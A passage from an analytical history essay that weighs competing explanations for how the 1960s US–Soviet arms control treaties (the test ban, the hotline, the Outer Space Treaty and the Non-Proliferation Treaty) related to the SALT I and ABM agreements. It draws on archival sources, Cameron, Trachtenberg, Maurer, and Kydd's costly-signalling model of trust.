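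The admission became easier under Nixon. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, attributes his decision to take part in the talks to "the arrival of strategic parity". This is a clear statement of the parity argument by an official historian, but the chapter does not quote a document in which Nixon gave parity as his reason.

### The price of American missile defences

American officials worried most about the cost of missile defence. Estimates varied with the size of the system. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon plan for the fiscal years 1967 to 1971, put the Army's full version of the Nike-X system at $15.7 billion to build and $861 million a year to run, and recommended against deployment. In March 1967 Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, gave the allies a range of about $4 billion to $40 billion in investment alone. The upper figure was more than half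 of annual US defence spending at the time. An effective system would also have needed better air defences and more fallout shelters.

The briefing by Cleveland (1967) explains why officials expected spending on defences to achieve so little. If the United States deployed defences, the Soviet Union would respond to keep its ability to retaliate. It had the technology to build more missiles, protect them better, fit them with decoys or extend its own defences. In its calculations, the Pentagon found no case in which either country could be confident of avoiding significant casualties, even if it struck first. Both countries would have spent more money and still be in the same stalemate.

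Here an official speaking before the talks began states the third premise of the parity-and-cost account almost exactly as its supporters do. The administration acted on it only in part. The budget for 1967–68 set aside about $440 million to keep developing Nike-X and another $375 million in case negotiations failed. In September 1967, with no talks in sight, McNamara announced a light missile defence directed mainly at China. The expense had deterred the administration from building a full defence against Soviet missiles but not from building a smaller one.

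The Vietnam War made every other programme harder to afford. When they met in June 1967, Johnson told Kosygin that he was under pressure to spend some $40 billion on missile defences, and linked the missile talks to lower military spending. Kosygin answered that he could not see how the United States would cut spending while it was spending up to $20 billion a year on the war. The exchange shows that both leaders had the cost in mind, and that the war both strained the American budget and gave Moscow a reason to put off the talks that might have eased the strain.

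By 1969 political opposition limited American missile defence. Nixon had proposed Safeguard, a twelve-site system to protect ICBM fields and guard against accidental launches or a small Chinese attack. In August the Senate split evenly on funding it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, attributes the weak support to worries about the arms race, the influence of the military and its suppliers, and doubts that the technology would work. Congress began paying for two sites but never funded the whole system.

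Safeguard had survived by a single vote, which made it a poor basis for a long competition. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), the administration's own notes for explaining SALT I, advises speakers to argue that Safeguard would have remained limited in any case and that an ABM race carried a great risk of losing political support. It adds that the United States could not compete with the Soviet Union in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978. Speakers were to ask listeners to compare the agreement with what would happen without it, rather than with an ideal agreement.

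People writing notes to sell an agreement are likely to stress how bad the alternatives were, so the notes are imperfect evidence of Nixon's motives three years earlier. But the worry was real enough to recur in private when officials prepared for the next round of talks in autumn 1972. Kissinger doubted then that Congress would pay for the extra launchers needed to match the Soviet total.

The Senate vote took place after Nixon had decided to negotiate and more than a year after Moscow had agreed to, so it can help explain why the United States accepted such tight limits on missile defence in 1972, but not why the talks were arranged. The senators' objections, as Burr reports them, were also not chiefly about cost. Many senators had absorbed the argument, which experts had been making since about 1960, that missile defences would feed the arms race. The parity-and-cost account tends to treat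 the opposition in Congress as a budget constraint, when it came partly from this argument.

The talks also added to the pressure. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip for Soviet concessions on offensive missiles. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed, as one option, restricting ABMs to Moscow and Washington. Burr thinks the White House may have expected a refusal, which would have helped it ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation was interested. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, then worried that the news would leak and damage the case for Safeguard in Congress. Burr judges that by the middle of 1971 the momentum towards a strict limit was irresistible.

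### Soviet spending and priorities

There is much less evidence about Soviet costs. Norris and colleagues note that the Soviet government published virtually nothing about its own forces, and American officials often had to infer Soviet costs from American ones. Cleveland's figure of $20 billion or more for a full Soviet missile defence came from assuming that it would cost at least as much as a comparable American system.

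American officials did know that the Soviet leadership argued about money. Cleveland told the NATO allies that these debates left no doubt that any large new military programme would take resources from something else. Yet the Soviet Union had begun to deploy missile defences around Moscow. Cleveland thought that if the leaders felt the strain, they might spread the work over more years or build a smaller system.

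In Cameron's account, Johnson and McNamara believed that an arms race would strain the Soviet economy so badly that Moscow would accept American superiority. Cameron calls this economic determinism. The two men assumed that every modernising country would put living standards ahead of its other goals, as Americans supposed they would themselves. Cameron finds similar reasoning behind the bombing of North Vietnam, and so traces both the search for détente and the escalation of the war to the same outlook.

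The criticism is serious for the economic side of the parity-and-cost account because Johnson and McNamara in effect tested it. They waited for economic pressure to push Moscow into an agreement, and Moscow built missiles instead. The CIA history similarly concludes that the agency's forecasts failed to recognise the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. It adds that this policy eventually helped to destroy the Soviet economy, but that damage built up over decades and need not have affected Soviet decisions in 1968.

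Soviet priorities seem to have shifted during the decade. In summer 1963, when the Soviet Union had about 80 ICBMs, Khrushchev told Western negotiators in Moscow that it had enough missiles, and suggested freezing or reducing military budgets. He may have been bluffing, or may really have preferred to save the money. Either way, under the leaders who replaced him in October 1964, the Soviet Union had nearly nine times as many ICBMs by the end of 1967 as in summer 1963.

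The Soviet Union kept building missile launchers while its diplomats negotiated, adding 494 for ICBMs and 282 on submarines between the end of 1969 and the end of 1972. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) lists 1,527 working ICBM launchers and another 91 under construction in the week of the Moscow summit. If the Soviet government had come to the talks to save money, it would have had reason to slow down sooner.

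Two points weaken the objection. A country that expects a freeze has an incentive to start as many silos as it can before the deadline, and the Interim Agreement did let both sides finish what they had under construction. Soviet ICBM construction also slowed, from 308 additional launchers in 1970 to 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. The slowdown might reflect cost, but it might equally mean that the Soviet military had nearly completed a planned force, and it is hard to tell which without Soviet budget papers. The submarine programme continued at 90 or more launchers a year throughout this period.

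The Soviet Union clearly held back only in missile defence. In August 1970, CIA analysts reported that it had significantly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the system. Cost may have played a part, since money spent on a defence that does not work is wasted, but the analysts gave a military reason. Adler suggests that Soviet leaders hoped in 1972 to move money to the civilian economy, which is plausible for defences but fits badly with what they were doing about offensive missiles.

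### Which kind of parity, and why then

Parity can explain the timing of arms limits only if it is clearly defined. The U.S. Department of Defense history defines it as each side's ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, even after a devastating first strike. By that definition, it is unclear whether anything changed in 1968. An American news commentary from that year, reprinted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), held that the superpowers had been in a nuclear stalemate for the past decade and that numbers of weapons alone had lost their meaning.

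The commentator probably dated the stalemate too early. In October 1963 only about 20 of the Soviet ICBM launchers were in hardened silos, and the rest would have been exposed to a first strike. The Soviet ability to retaliate grew gradually as the country added protected missiles. McNamara acknowledged that ability in September 1967, when Moscow was still not answering requests to set a date for talks.

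When Moscow agreed to negotiate in June 1968, it had not caught up with the United States on any common measure of strategic strength. It had no more than 909 ICBMs and 138 submarine missiles, against 1,054 and 656 for the United States. It also had roughly a quarter as many strategic warheads. Pentagon figures that Norris and colleagues reprint show 4,200 American warheads and 1,100 Soviet ones in September 1968, and 5,700 and 2,500 by the middle of 1972.

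Supporters can answer that leaders look ahead. Soviet officials knew how many silos they had under construction and could expect to match the United States in ICBMs before any treaty took effect. This is reasonable and probably explains why Moscow was more relaxed about talks in 1968 than in 1964. But it makes the account less precise about timing, because a government confident about its future strength could have agreed at almost any time after 1966. Kosygin had accepted an exchange of views in February 1967, when the Soviet ICBM force was less than half the size of the American one.

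Other influences must explain the exact timing. ACDA's history attributes better relations in early 1968 to easing tension over the Middle East and progress on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some people close to the discussions were thinking about the American political calendar. Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that October about plans for scientists to meet in Moscow, and passed on word that official talks probably could not begin before the 1968 presidential election.

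The United States and the Soviet Union had almost the same number of ICBMs when SALT opened in November 1969, but this was partly an accident. Kosygin had proposed holding the first meeting on 30 September 1968, when the Soviet Union would still have been at least about 150 ICBMs behind. Soviet construction closed the gap during the delay that followed the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Moscow had therefore been ready to negotiate before it reached parity.

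Parity helps explain some of what the two governments signed. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, and the Pentagon's historian treats this as compensation for the American lead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. The two sides could accept unequal numbers because each thought the forces as a whole were roughly in balance. In 1964, when the United States was ahead in almost everything, the Soviet Union would have had no comparable advantage in long-range missiles to offset the American advantages.

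The strategic balance explains less about the ABM Treaty. Two equal powers could have banned missile defences completely or allowed hundreds of interceptors on each side, and Washington considered versions of both. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban was probably not in the American interest, partly because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. The two sites the treaty eventually allowed each country matched work already under way. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, the United States was building them near its silos at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and neither had much interest in adding the other's kind of site.

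## The case that the treaties had shared causes

The Soviet Union had only about 80 working ICBMs when it signed the test ban in August 1963, so the approach of parity cannot explain that treaty. Supporters of the shared-causes account look for interests that both governments had before the Soviet buildup and kept after it. On this view, those interests led to both the small treaties and SALT, and the small treaties did not cause SALT.

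Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that American leaders used arms control to contain three threats to the balance of power: the dispute over Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons and, by the late 1960s, discontent at home and among allies with the costs of the Cold War. Soviet leaders had many of the same worries. The test ban dealt mainly with Germany, the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the spread of weapons, and SALT I with the discontent. Many studies instead explain Cold War arms control as a search for strategic stability, a condition in which neither side could gain by striking first. Cameron doubts this explanation because both countries went on adding warheads and improving their missiles after 1972.

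### Germany and the test ban

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany under American, British and French protection. In 1958 and again in 1961, Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Cameron draws on, thinks Khrushchev was mainly worried about West Germany, though many people in the West thought he was testing American resolve. No treaty had settled Germany's division, and a West German government with its own nuclear weapons might try to overturn it. By putting pressure on West Berlin, Moscow could make Washington take that danger seriously.

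By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would give up any nuclear ambitions. But he was unwilling to force this on the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who feared that the superpowers would impose neutrality next. After Khrushchev's failure in Cuba, the test ban offered a less direct way to restrain West Germany's nuclear ambitions. Any country without nuclear weapons that signed it would find them much harder to develop, and the treaty did not single out West Germany.

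American and Soviet officials also linked the ban to Berlin, though not in writing. West Germany would have less reason to want the bomb if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and would be wise to do without one if it wanted West Berlin to stay safe. Trachtenberg therefore describes the treaty as standing for a "web of understandings" between the superpowers and their allies.

According to Time's *Cold War*, the West German government feared that the ban, combined with a proposed non-aggression agreement, would raise East Germany's diplomatic standing and make reunification less likely. Kennedy answered that governments that do not recognise each other still sign treaties. Trachtenberg attributes Adenauer's eventual consent to domestic politics and West Germany's dependence on the United States. Washington also promised to keep a sizeable force in West Germany more or less permanently, and a West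 German nuclear programme would have put that promise at risk.

If Trachtenberg is right, the test ban helped settle the dispute most likely to start a war. That could also support the step-by-step account, since missile talks would have been harder during another Berlin crisis. But the ban would then have mattered as part of a European settlement rather than as practice for limiting missiles.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

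McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon build nuclear weapons: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. This threatened both superpowers, because a country with even a few bombs could resist pressure from either of them, and a nuclear war between smaller countries could draw both in. China's test in October 1964 showed that a poor country could make a bomb. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned Johnson's administration that it could not expect West Germany to hold back if countries such as India followed China. The German problem would then return despite the test ban.

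The main obstacle to a treaty was the proposed NATO nuclear force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries. In Cameron's account, signs that India was moving towards a nuclear weapon helped persuade both sides to compromise in the second half of 1966. Washington quietly let the proposal lapse. Moscow accepted a permanent West German seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group and stopped asking for the treaty to ban existing arrangements under which allied crews trained to deliver American weapons.

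Once the fleet was abandoned, the Soviets had one fewer objection to the missile freeze Johnson proposed in 1964, though their other objections remained. This is a rare case in which work on a smaller agreement removed an obstacle to strategic limits.

Non-proliferation was a good subject for agreement between rivals. McDonnell finds that great powers cooperate more readily on nuclear risks when neither expects the other to gain an advantage, leaders take a long view and cheating is hard to hide. A treaty that mainly restrained other countries met the first condition more easily than a limit on missiles, because every launcher that one superpower gave up changed the balance between the two.

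### Discontent and SALT

By 1967 American diplomats feared that the Soviet buildup would make West Europeans doubt that the United States would go to war for them. Allies might then make their own terms with Moscow or build their own weapons. The Soviet Union had similar trouble with its Eastern European allies. It crushed Czechoslovakia's bid for independence in 1968, while East Germany, Poland and Romania pressed for more autonomy.

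In the United States, opposition to the Vietnam War grew into opposition to new strategic weapons. By late 1970 SALT had stalled, military pressure on North Vietnam had achieved little and Nixon's approach to China had made no progress. Cameron argues that the White House needed a success on at least one issue and so sped up the arms talks, which led to the May 1971 announcement.

This part of the argument supports the shared-causes account least. The backlash over Vietnam did not exist in 1963, and it cannot explain why Johnson proposed a freeze in January 1964. The worry about allies in 1967 came largely from the growth of Soviet forces, which is the starting point of the parity-and-cost account. The three agreements shared a general interest in preserving the superpowers' position, but that interest was just as real in the years when Moscow refused to discuss missiles, so it cannot explain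 why Moscow agreed to discuss them in 1968.

### Why easy treaties come first

The Outer Space Treaty does not fit any of Cameron's three threats. A simpler explanation is that it required very little of the two governments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why such treaties are a poor guide to harder ones. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with less practice chose easier music.

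Governments also choose which treaties to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. As a result, most treaties require little and most parties comply. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A record of compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of how the same governments would behave under a deep one.

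They illustrate the difference with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A larger cut benefits both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Each country deters cheating by threatening to return to high tariffs for a time. A threat lasting *T* periods works if

*G* ≤ *L*(δ + δ² + … + δ*ᵀ*)

where *G* is the one-time gain from cheating, *L* is the cheater's loss in each period of punishment, and δ is the weight a government gives to each period compared with the one before. In their example δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent then needs a threat of only two periods. Even if the punishment lasted for ever, no cut deeper than about 37 per cent would hold.

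Decades of compliance with the Outer Space Treaty would not show that either government could resist cheating on a missile limit. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* records that Nixon praised the Outer Space and Antarctic treaties in March 1969 because they "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". SALT, however, had to deal with an arms race that had been going on for years.

The argument also helps explain the order of the agreements. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, expects rivals to begin with agreements that neither can gain by breaking, because mistrust is greatest at the start. His examples include rules for emergencies at sea and for reporting nuclear accidents. The hotline was similar, since a government that shut down its end would lose the link. More demanding agreements seem to need enforcement as well as good habits. Across a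 set of environmental treaties, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between how much a treaty required and how strongly the parties enforced it.

Downs and colleagues judge that the Interim Agreement was shallow too, because its limits stayed close to what each country already had or was building. If SALT I required so little change, the two countries had less need of the earlier agreements to reach it. But this judgement depends on a guess about how many silos the Soviet Union would have built without the agreement.

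### Testing after the test ban

Small agreements might even get in the way of larger ones. Once a treaty has dealt with the part of a problem the public most dislikes, governments may feel less pressure to deal with the rest. The test ban ended radioactive fallout from American and Soviet atmospheric tests, but both countries kept testing underground. By the usual public counts, the United States carried out about 330 nuclear tests before the treaty and about 700 after it, and the Soviet Union about 220 before and 490 after. But neither country ever again tested as often as it had in 1962.

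The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests
- modern, well-staffed weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy accepted the conditions. The price of a partial ban thus included a promise to keep doing what a comprehensive ban would have stopped.

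After the partial test ban treaty was signed, Moscow withdrew Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections a year under a comprehensive ban, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years. Detection then improved so much that by July 1965 the agency thought three inspections would be as useful as seven would have been in 1963. If the Soviet offer had still been open, the two sides might have agreed on a number.

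By then the Joint Chiefs had turned against a comprehensive test ban. In August 1965 they concluded that its military disadvantages outweighed its advantages, and the following January they argued that the country needed more tests to develop missile defences and MIRVs. ACDA proposed a compromise that would ban only explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75. By May 1966 it had evidence that only about one earthquake a year above that level would be hard to tell from an explosion. The Committee of Principals still could not agree, and the American position did not change for two years.

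The Soviet government did no more to revive a comprehensive test ban. It refused technical talks in late 1966, and the British Foreign Office concluded that the Soviets wanted to go on testing. In 1967, the US and Soviet delegations in Geneva were so busy with the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they went months without mentioning a comprehensive ban.

Work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty took time and attention from a comprehensive nuclear test ban, but it also helped keep that goal alive. In May 1968 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that if Washington publicly gave up on a comprehensive ban, it would struggle to persuade countries to sign the treaty. A comprehensive test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force.

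The partial ban may not have prevented a complete one. Negotiators were already deadlocked over inspections in 1963, so the alternative may have been no treaty. But the partial ban still let both militaries test legally, and the new weapons then gave them reasons to defend testing. There is less evidence that the small agreements displaced SALT, since Johnson kept asking for missile talks while his officials negotiated the other treaties. When the superpowers proposed in 1969 to ban nuclear weapons from the seabed, Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea* pointed out that the ban was no substitute for the delayed talks.

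### Agreements sought for advantage

McNamara defended the test ban in the Senate partly on the ground that it could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. Arguments of this kind are common in the history of arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different idea of what causes wars:

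- Disarmament appeals to people who blame arms industries and other groups that profit from military competition. They want fewer weapons and weaker lobbies for them.
- Stability appeals to those who blame weapons that reward striking first. They want to limit those weapons and keep the ones that make retaliation certain.
- Advantage appeals to those who blame aggressive states. They want agreements that hold such states back more than their own.

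Officials with different purposes can support the same treaty, so a signature does not show that two governments have become more cooperative. Maurer's main example is the ABM Treaty. Gerard Smith at ACDA and William Rogers, the secretary of state, wanted to limit missile defences because they thought them destabilising. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could build. But by autumn 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two sites in the near future, so they supported a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level.

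When Congress later seemed willing to fund sites around more missile fields, Laird and Packard changed their minds. In 1971 the Pentagon pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, but Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal terms. The Pentagon did secure the right to keep testing components. Pentagon officials who hoped to leave the treaty one day also helped secure a withdrawal clause, borrowed from the test ban, that Smith's side and the Soviet delegation considered unnecessary.

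Maurer's evidence also weakens the claim that a single American interest lay behind all the agreements. The ABM Treaty was possible because American officials who disagreed about its purpose each had a reason to support it. Maurer acknowledges that the evidence about Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

### Shared causes and real help

Two governments can want a test ban and a missile treaty for the same reasons and still reach the missile treaty sooner because they had already negotiated the test ban. Cameron allows for this possibility when he writes that American officials discovered only gradually, through sustained diplomacy, how many of their worries Moscow shared. A common interest cannot produce an agreement until each side has some idea that the other shares it. Cameron recommends patient, piecemeal negotiation for that reason, and warns that the strategy of the 1960s looks much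 clearer in hindsight than it did at the time.

But Cameron credits diplomacy in general, and governments can learn from talks that fail. The test moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years before Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. The two governments signed the test ban less than two years later. They made progress without an unbroken run of successes, though what their negotiators had learned during the moratorium may have helped.

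The selection argument is similarly limited. Compliance with easy treaties is weak evidence of readiness for hard ones, but the easy treaties could still have changed what officials knew or whom they could call on. Historians can compare the three accounts by asking what they would expect to find in the records if each were true.

| | Step-by-step account | Parity-and-cost account | Shared-causes account |
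|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Leaders grow more confident after each agreement and give the other side's compliance as a reason | Leaders stay suspicious but prefer limits to another round of building | Confidence follows crises and common dangers more than treaties |
| Offices | People and files from earlier treaties influence the main decisions in SALT | Military and budget officials drive the decisions, and treaty staff mostly draft | The same people may work on both, but their earlier treaties make little difference |
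| Verification | Officials accept satellites because earlier agreements worked without inspectors | Officials accept satellites once they can count launchers well enough | Each agreement covers what both sides can already check |
| Date of the talks | Moscow or Washington moves because a small agreement has succeeded | Talks follow the narrowing of the missile gap and the rising cost of defences | Small agreements and missile talks advance or stall together as common dangers change |

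## Whether trust grew between 1963 and 1969

If the small agreements helped produce SALT by building trust, leaders in Washington and Moscow should have trusted each other more in 1969 than in 1963. Trust here means one government's estimate of how likely the other is to keep a bargain when it could gain by cheating. It differs from a good atmosphere, because leaders can get along well while each expects the other to cheat. It also differs from predictability, because a government may feel sure that its rival will break an agreement at the first opportunity, or will keep one only because satellites would expose a violation.

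### Cheap steps and costly ones

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) argues that rivals can build trust through costly signals, which are steps that an untrustworthy government would be reluctant to take. The other side learns almost nothing from a step that any government would take, whatever its intentions.

Suppose American officials put the chance that the Soviet government is trustworthy at 30 per cent. Out of 100 governments that look like this one, 30 would be trustworthy and 70 would not. The Soviet government then takes a step that 90 per cent of trustworthy governments would take, but so would 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones. That makes 27 trustworthy governments and 56 untrustworthy ones, so the new estimate is

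27 / (27 + 56) ≈ 33 per cent

If only 20 per cent of untrustworthy governments would take the step, 14 of the 70 would do so, and the estimate becomes

27 / (27 + 14) ≈ 66 per cent

Four steps that each required little sacrifice would raise the estimate from 30 to only about 41 per cent, even if each supplied new evidence. Thirteen such steps would be needed to match one that required a large sacrifice. Refusing a small step would change the estimate more than taking it. In the first example, a refusal would lower the estimate to about 18 per cent.

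How much trust a government needs before it cooperates depends on what it stands to lose. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version of Kydd's game in which a benign player scores 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. If benign partners cooperate and hostile ones do not, a benign player who puts the chance of a benign partner at *p* can expect 2*p* − (1 − *p*) from cooperating and *p* from refusing. Cooperating has the higher expected score only if *p* is above one half, so an estimate of 33 per cent is too low and one of 66 per cent is high enough.

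In Kydd's theory, hostile and benign governments lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only a hostile government gives up a gain by not cheating. A benign government should therefore accept somewhat larger risks than a hostile one. The first step has to be big enough to tempt a hostile government to cheat, but small enough for a benign one to risk. Kydd holds that such a step always exists, however low trust is at the start.

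When Yoder and Haynes tested this theory in a laboratory, players did build trust best when the stakes were moderate. But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation harder. Even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt.

A government can also explain away a major concession by its rival. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of how American officials judged Soviet intentions, describes their response to two Soviet moves in May 1955. On 10 May, Moscow made a disarmament proposal nearly identical to the last Western one. Five days later, it signed the treaty that ended the occupation of Austria. President Eisenhower had said that signing it would show good faith. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, concluded that economic trouble had forced the Soviet leaders to act, and did not change his opinion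 of them.

Wheeler (2008) objects to Kydd's whole approach. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, Wheeler argues that real trust means expecting others to do what is right, even when they would gain more by breaking a promise. Few agreements between enemies could meet that standard, though it may describe trust between friends. A belief that the rival would prefer cooperation to cheating would have been enough to make missile limits easier.

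### How much the four agreements cost

Nobody can measure how likely an untrustworthy Soviet government would have been to sign each agreement of the 1960s, but we can consider what it would have given up by signing. The hotline required it to give up almost nothing. Even a government planning to expand would want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and it could also use the link to mislead its rival.

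Foy Kohler, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought that the Soviet Union wanted the Outer Space Treaty because it could not afford an arms race in space. A hostile government short of money would have signed for the same reason, so the treaty is little evidence that trust had grown.

Both militaries gave up more under the test ban, since they could no longer test large weapons in the atmosphere. The United States was better at underground testing, so the Soviet signature was probably stronger evidence of goodwill than the American one. But even a hostile Soviet government would have had a reason to sign, because it would have wanted to restrain West Germany. Atmospheric explosions are also hard to hide, so years of compliance were little evidence of what Moscow would do if it could cheat in secret.

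The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States revealed more about its intentions during the negotiations, when it gave up the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. That gave Soviet leaders some evidence that it would not share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave under a limit on its own missiles.

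By Kydd's test, the hotline and the Outer Space Treaty should have built hardly any trust, and the other two treaties perhaps a little.

### From the test ban to the "freeze"

American assessments from early 1964 show little new confidence in Moscow. Dobrynin had proposed a summit for that year, but the Office of the Historian reports that Bundy thought one unwise without some "very large new step forward". The CIA expected Khrushchev's wish to save money on defence to soften the tone of Soviet policy, not to produce major concessions. In a second study in February, six months after the test ban, the CIA said that basic settlements would require a deeper change in the Soviet outlook.

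The atmosphere was better than these assessments suggest. Johnson and Khrushchev exchanged private messages during 1964, congratulated each other on cutting the production of fissile material for weapons, and discussed a joint study of desalination. Khrushchev promised to withdraw 15,000 troops from Eastern Europe. His colleagues removed him in October, so any trust that rested on him personally had to be rebuilt. Kohler expected the new leaders to be less interested in finding common ground but more careful to avoid a military clash, so he thought they were more predictable but not more trustworthy.

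The two governments had been exchanging invitations for a presidential visit a few weeks before Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in February 1965, while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi. Mobs acting under official guidance then attacked the American embassy in Moscow twice within a month. In August Kohler reported that the Soviet government had put relations into a "freeze".

Despite the freeze, the two governments had signed agreements on cultural exchanges and civil aviation by the end of 1966, which Gromyko called "minor matters", and had made good progress on the Outer Space Treaty and some on non-proliferation. Embassy officials called the freeze "controlled" because Moscow made exceptions where it saw a strong national interest. This pattern fits the shared-causes account better than a growth of trust. If confidence in American promises had driven the agreements, they should have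 suffered with the rest of the relationship when Soviet leaders began calling the Americans aggressors and barbarians.

Progress on one small agreement did help another in early 1967. Johnson was pressing the Senate to approve a consular convention that had waited since 1964, and Dobrynin asked the reason for the campaign. Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy as national security adviser, answered that progress on non-proliferation had made it a good time to "create a good atmosphere". The Senate approved the convention in March. Yet Rostow was explaining the timing of a vote on consulates, which involved much less risk than a limit on missiles. Meanwhile, Dobrynin was telling Thompson that Moscow saw American peace moves in Vietnam as cover for escalation.

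### The hotline in the June 1967 war

The hotline had its first serious test on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Kosygin and Johnson used it to exchange messages throughout the fighting. On 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act independently, with military force if necessary. He added that this might bring it into conflict with the United States. Israel and Syria stopped fighting that day.

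The hotline worked as its designers intended, because Johnson could read Kosygin's warning quickly and answer him. Johnson did not have to trust Kosygin's intentions to use it. Either leader could send threats over the link as easily as reassurances, and a government that expected to cheat on a missile treaty would have had as much reason as an honest one to keep the link open during a war. The hotline may still have helped SALT indirectly by making a superpower clash less likely, since a clash could have delayed missile talks for years.

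### What Kosygin heard at Glassboro

Two weeks later Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro. Johnson afterwards described the meetings to Eisenhower as "pleasant, no vitriolic stuff", but the discussion of missiles went badly from the start.

McNamara wanted to stop a race in defences. The obvious weakness of this position in Soviet eyes was that an agreement limited to defences would have left the larger American missile force in place. At lunch on 23 June, according to notes Read later compiled, Kosygin said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that he had proposed exactly that, and Johnson repeated this in the afternoon. Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin had earlier criticised this way of thinking as commercial.

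The misunderstanding persisted two days later. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the lunch of 25 June records Kosygin's complaint that the American proposals seemed to cover "defensive systems only", which Johnson again denied. The president asked twice during the meal when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin did not name a date or place. He offered to return from Moscow with a team of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but again put Vietnam and the Middle East first.

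Both leaders nominally wanted talks on the same subject. Kosygin may have doubted Johnson's assurances, misunderstood McNamara or wanted to delay. Thompson's letter to Rusk of 4 August (National Security Archive, 1967) gives some support to each explanation. Dobrynin told Thompson that there had probably been a misunderstanding. He thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak before so many people, because McNamara had been much more convincing in private. The lunch had also ended before McNamara finished.

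But Dobrynin then described a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement used technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. He still had to insist, as he had to Gromyko in March, that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage, and he did not think Moscow believed him, four years after the test ban.

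The spread of nuclear weapons was easier to discuss than missile limits. The U.S. State Department notes that Rusk and Gromyko discussed non-proliferation at Glassboro on 23 June while Johnson and Kosygin met. Progress on the non-proliferation treaty had not given Kosygin enough confidence to set a date for missile talks.

### Larson's case for trust

Political scientist Deborah Welch Larson makes the best case that episodes like this one mattered. According to Menrva Books' summary of her *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), she argues that American and Soviet goals were often complementary, so agreements should have been within reach, but the two governments missed many chances to control the arms race because neither trusted the other. She examines five possible turning points in their relations, combining ideas about trust from economics, psychology and game theory.

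Larson's argument challenges both rival accounts. If common interests had been enough, as in the shared-causes account, complementary goals should have led to agreements more reliably. If the lack of parity had been the only obstacle, better relations could not have helped before the Soviet buildup was complete. Glassboro seems to be the kind of case Larson has in mind, because both leaders said they wanted to limit offensive and defensive weapons and spend less on them, yet they could not arrange a meeting of experts.

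The Soviet Union was catching up in ICBMs, however, and every month without an agreement improved its bargaining position, which could also explain the delay. A Soviet leader who fully trusted Johnson might still have chosen to wait. To show that mistrust prevented an agreement in 1967, one would need to identify terms that both sides would have accepted if each had been sure of the other's compliance. The American and Soviet statements at Glassboro are not detailed enough for that.

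Larson's argument also does not show that small agreements build trust. If mistrust was still blocking missile talks in the summer of 1967, three of the four agreements had not removed it. Supporters of the step-by-step account would have to show that trust grew in the following year.

### Before and after Czechoslovakia

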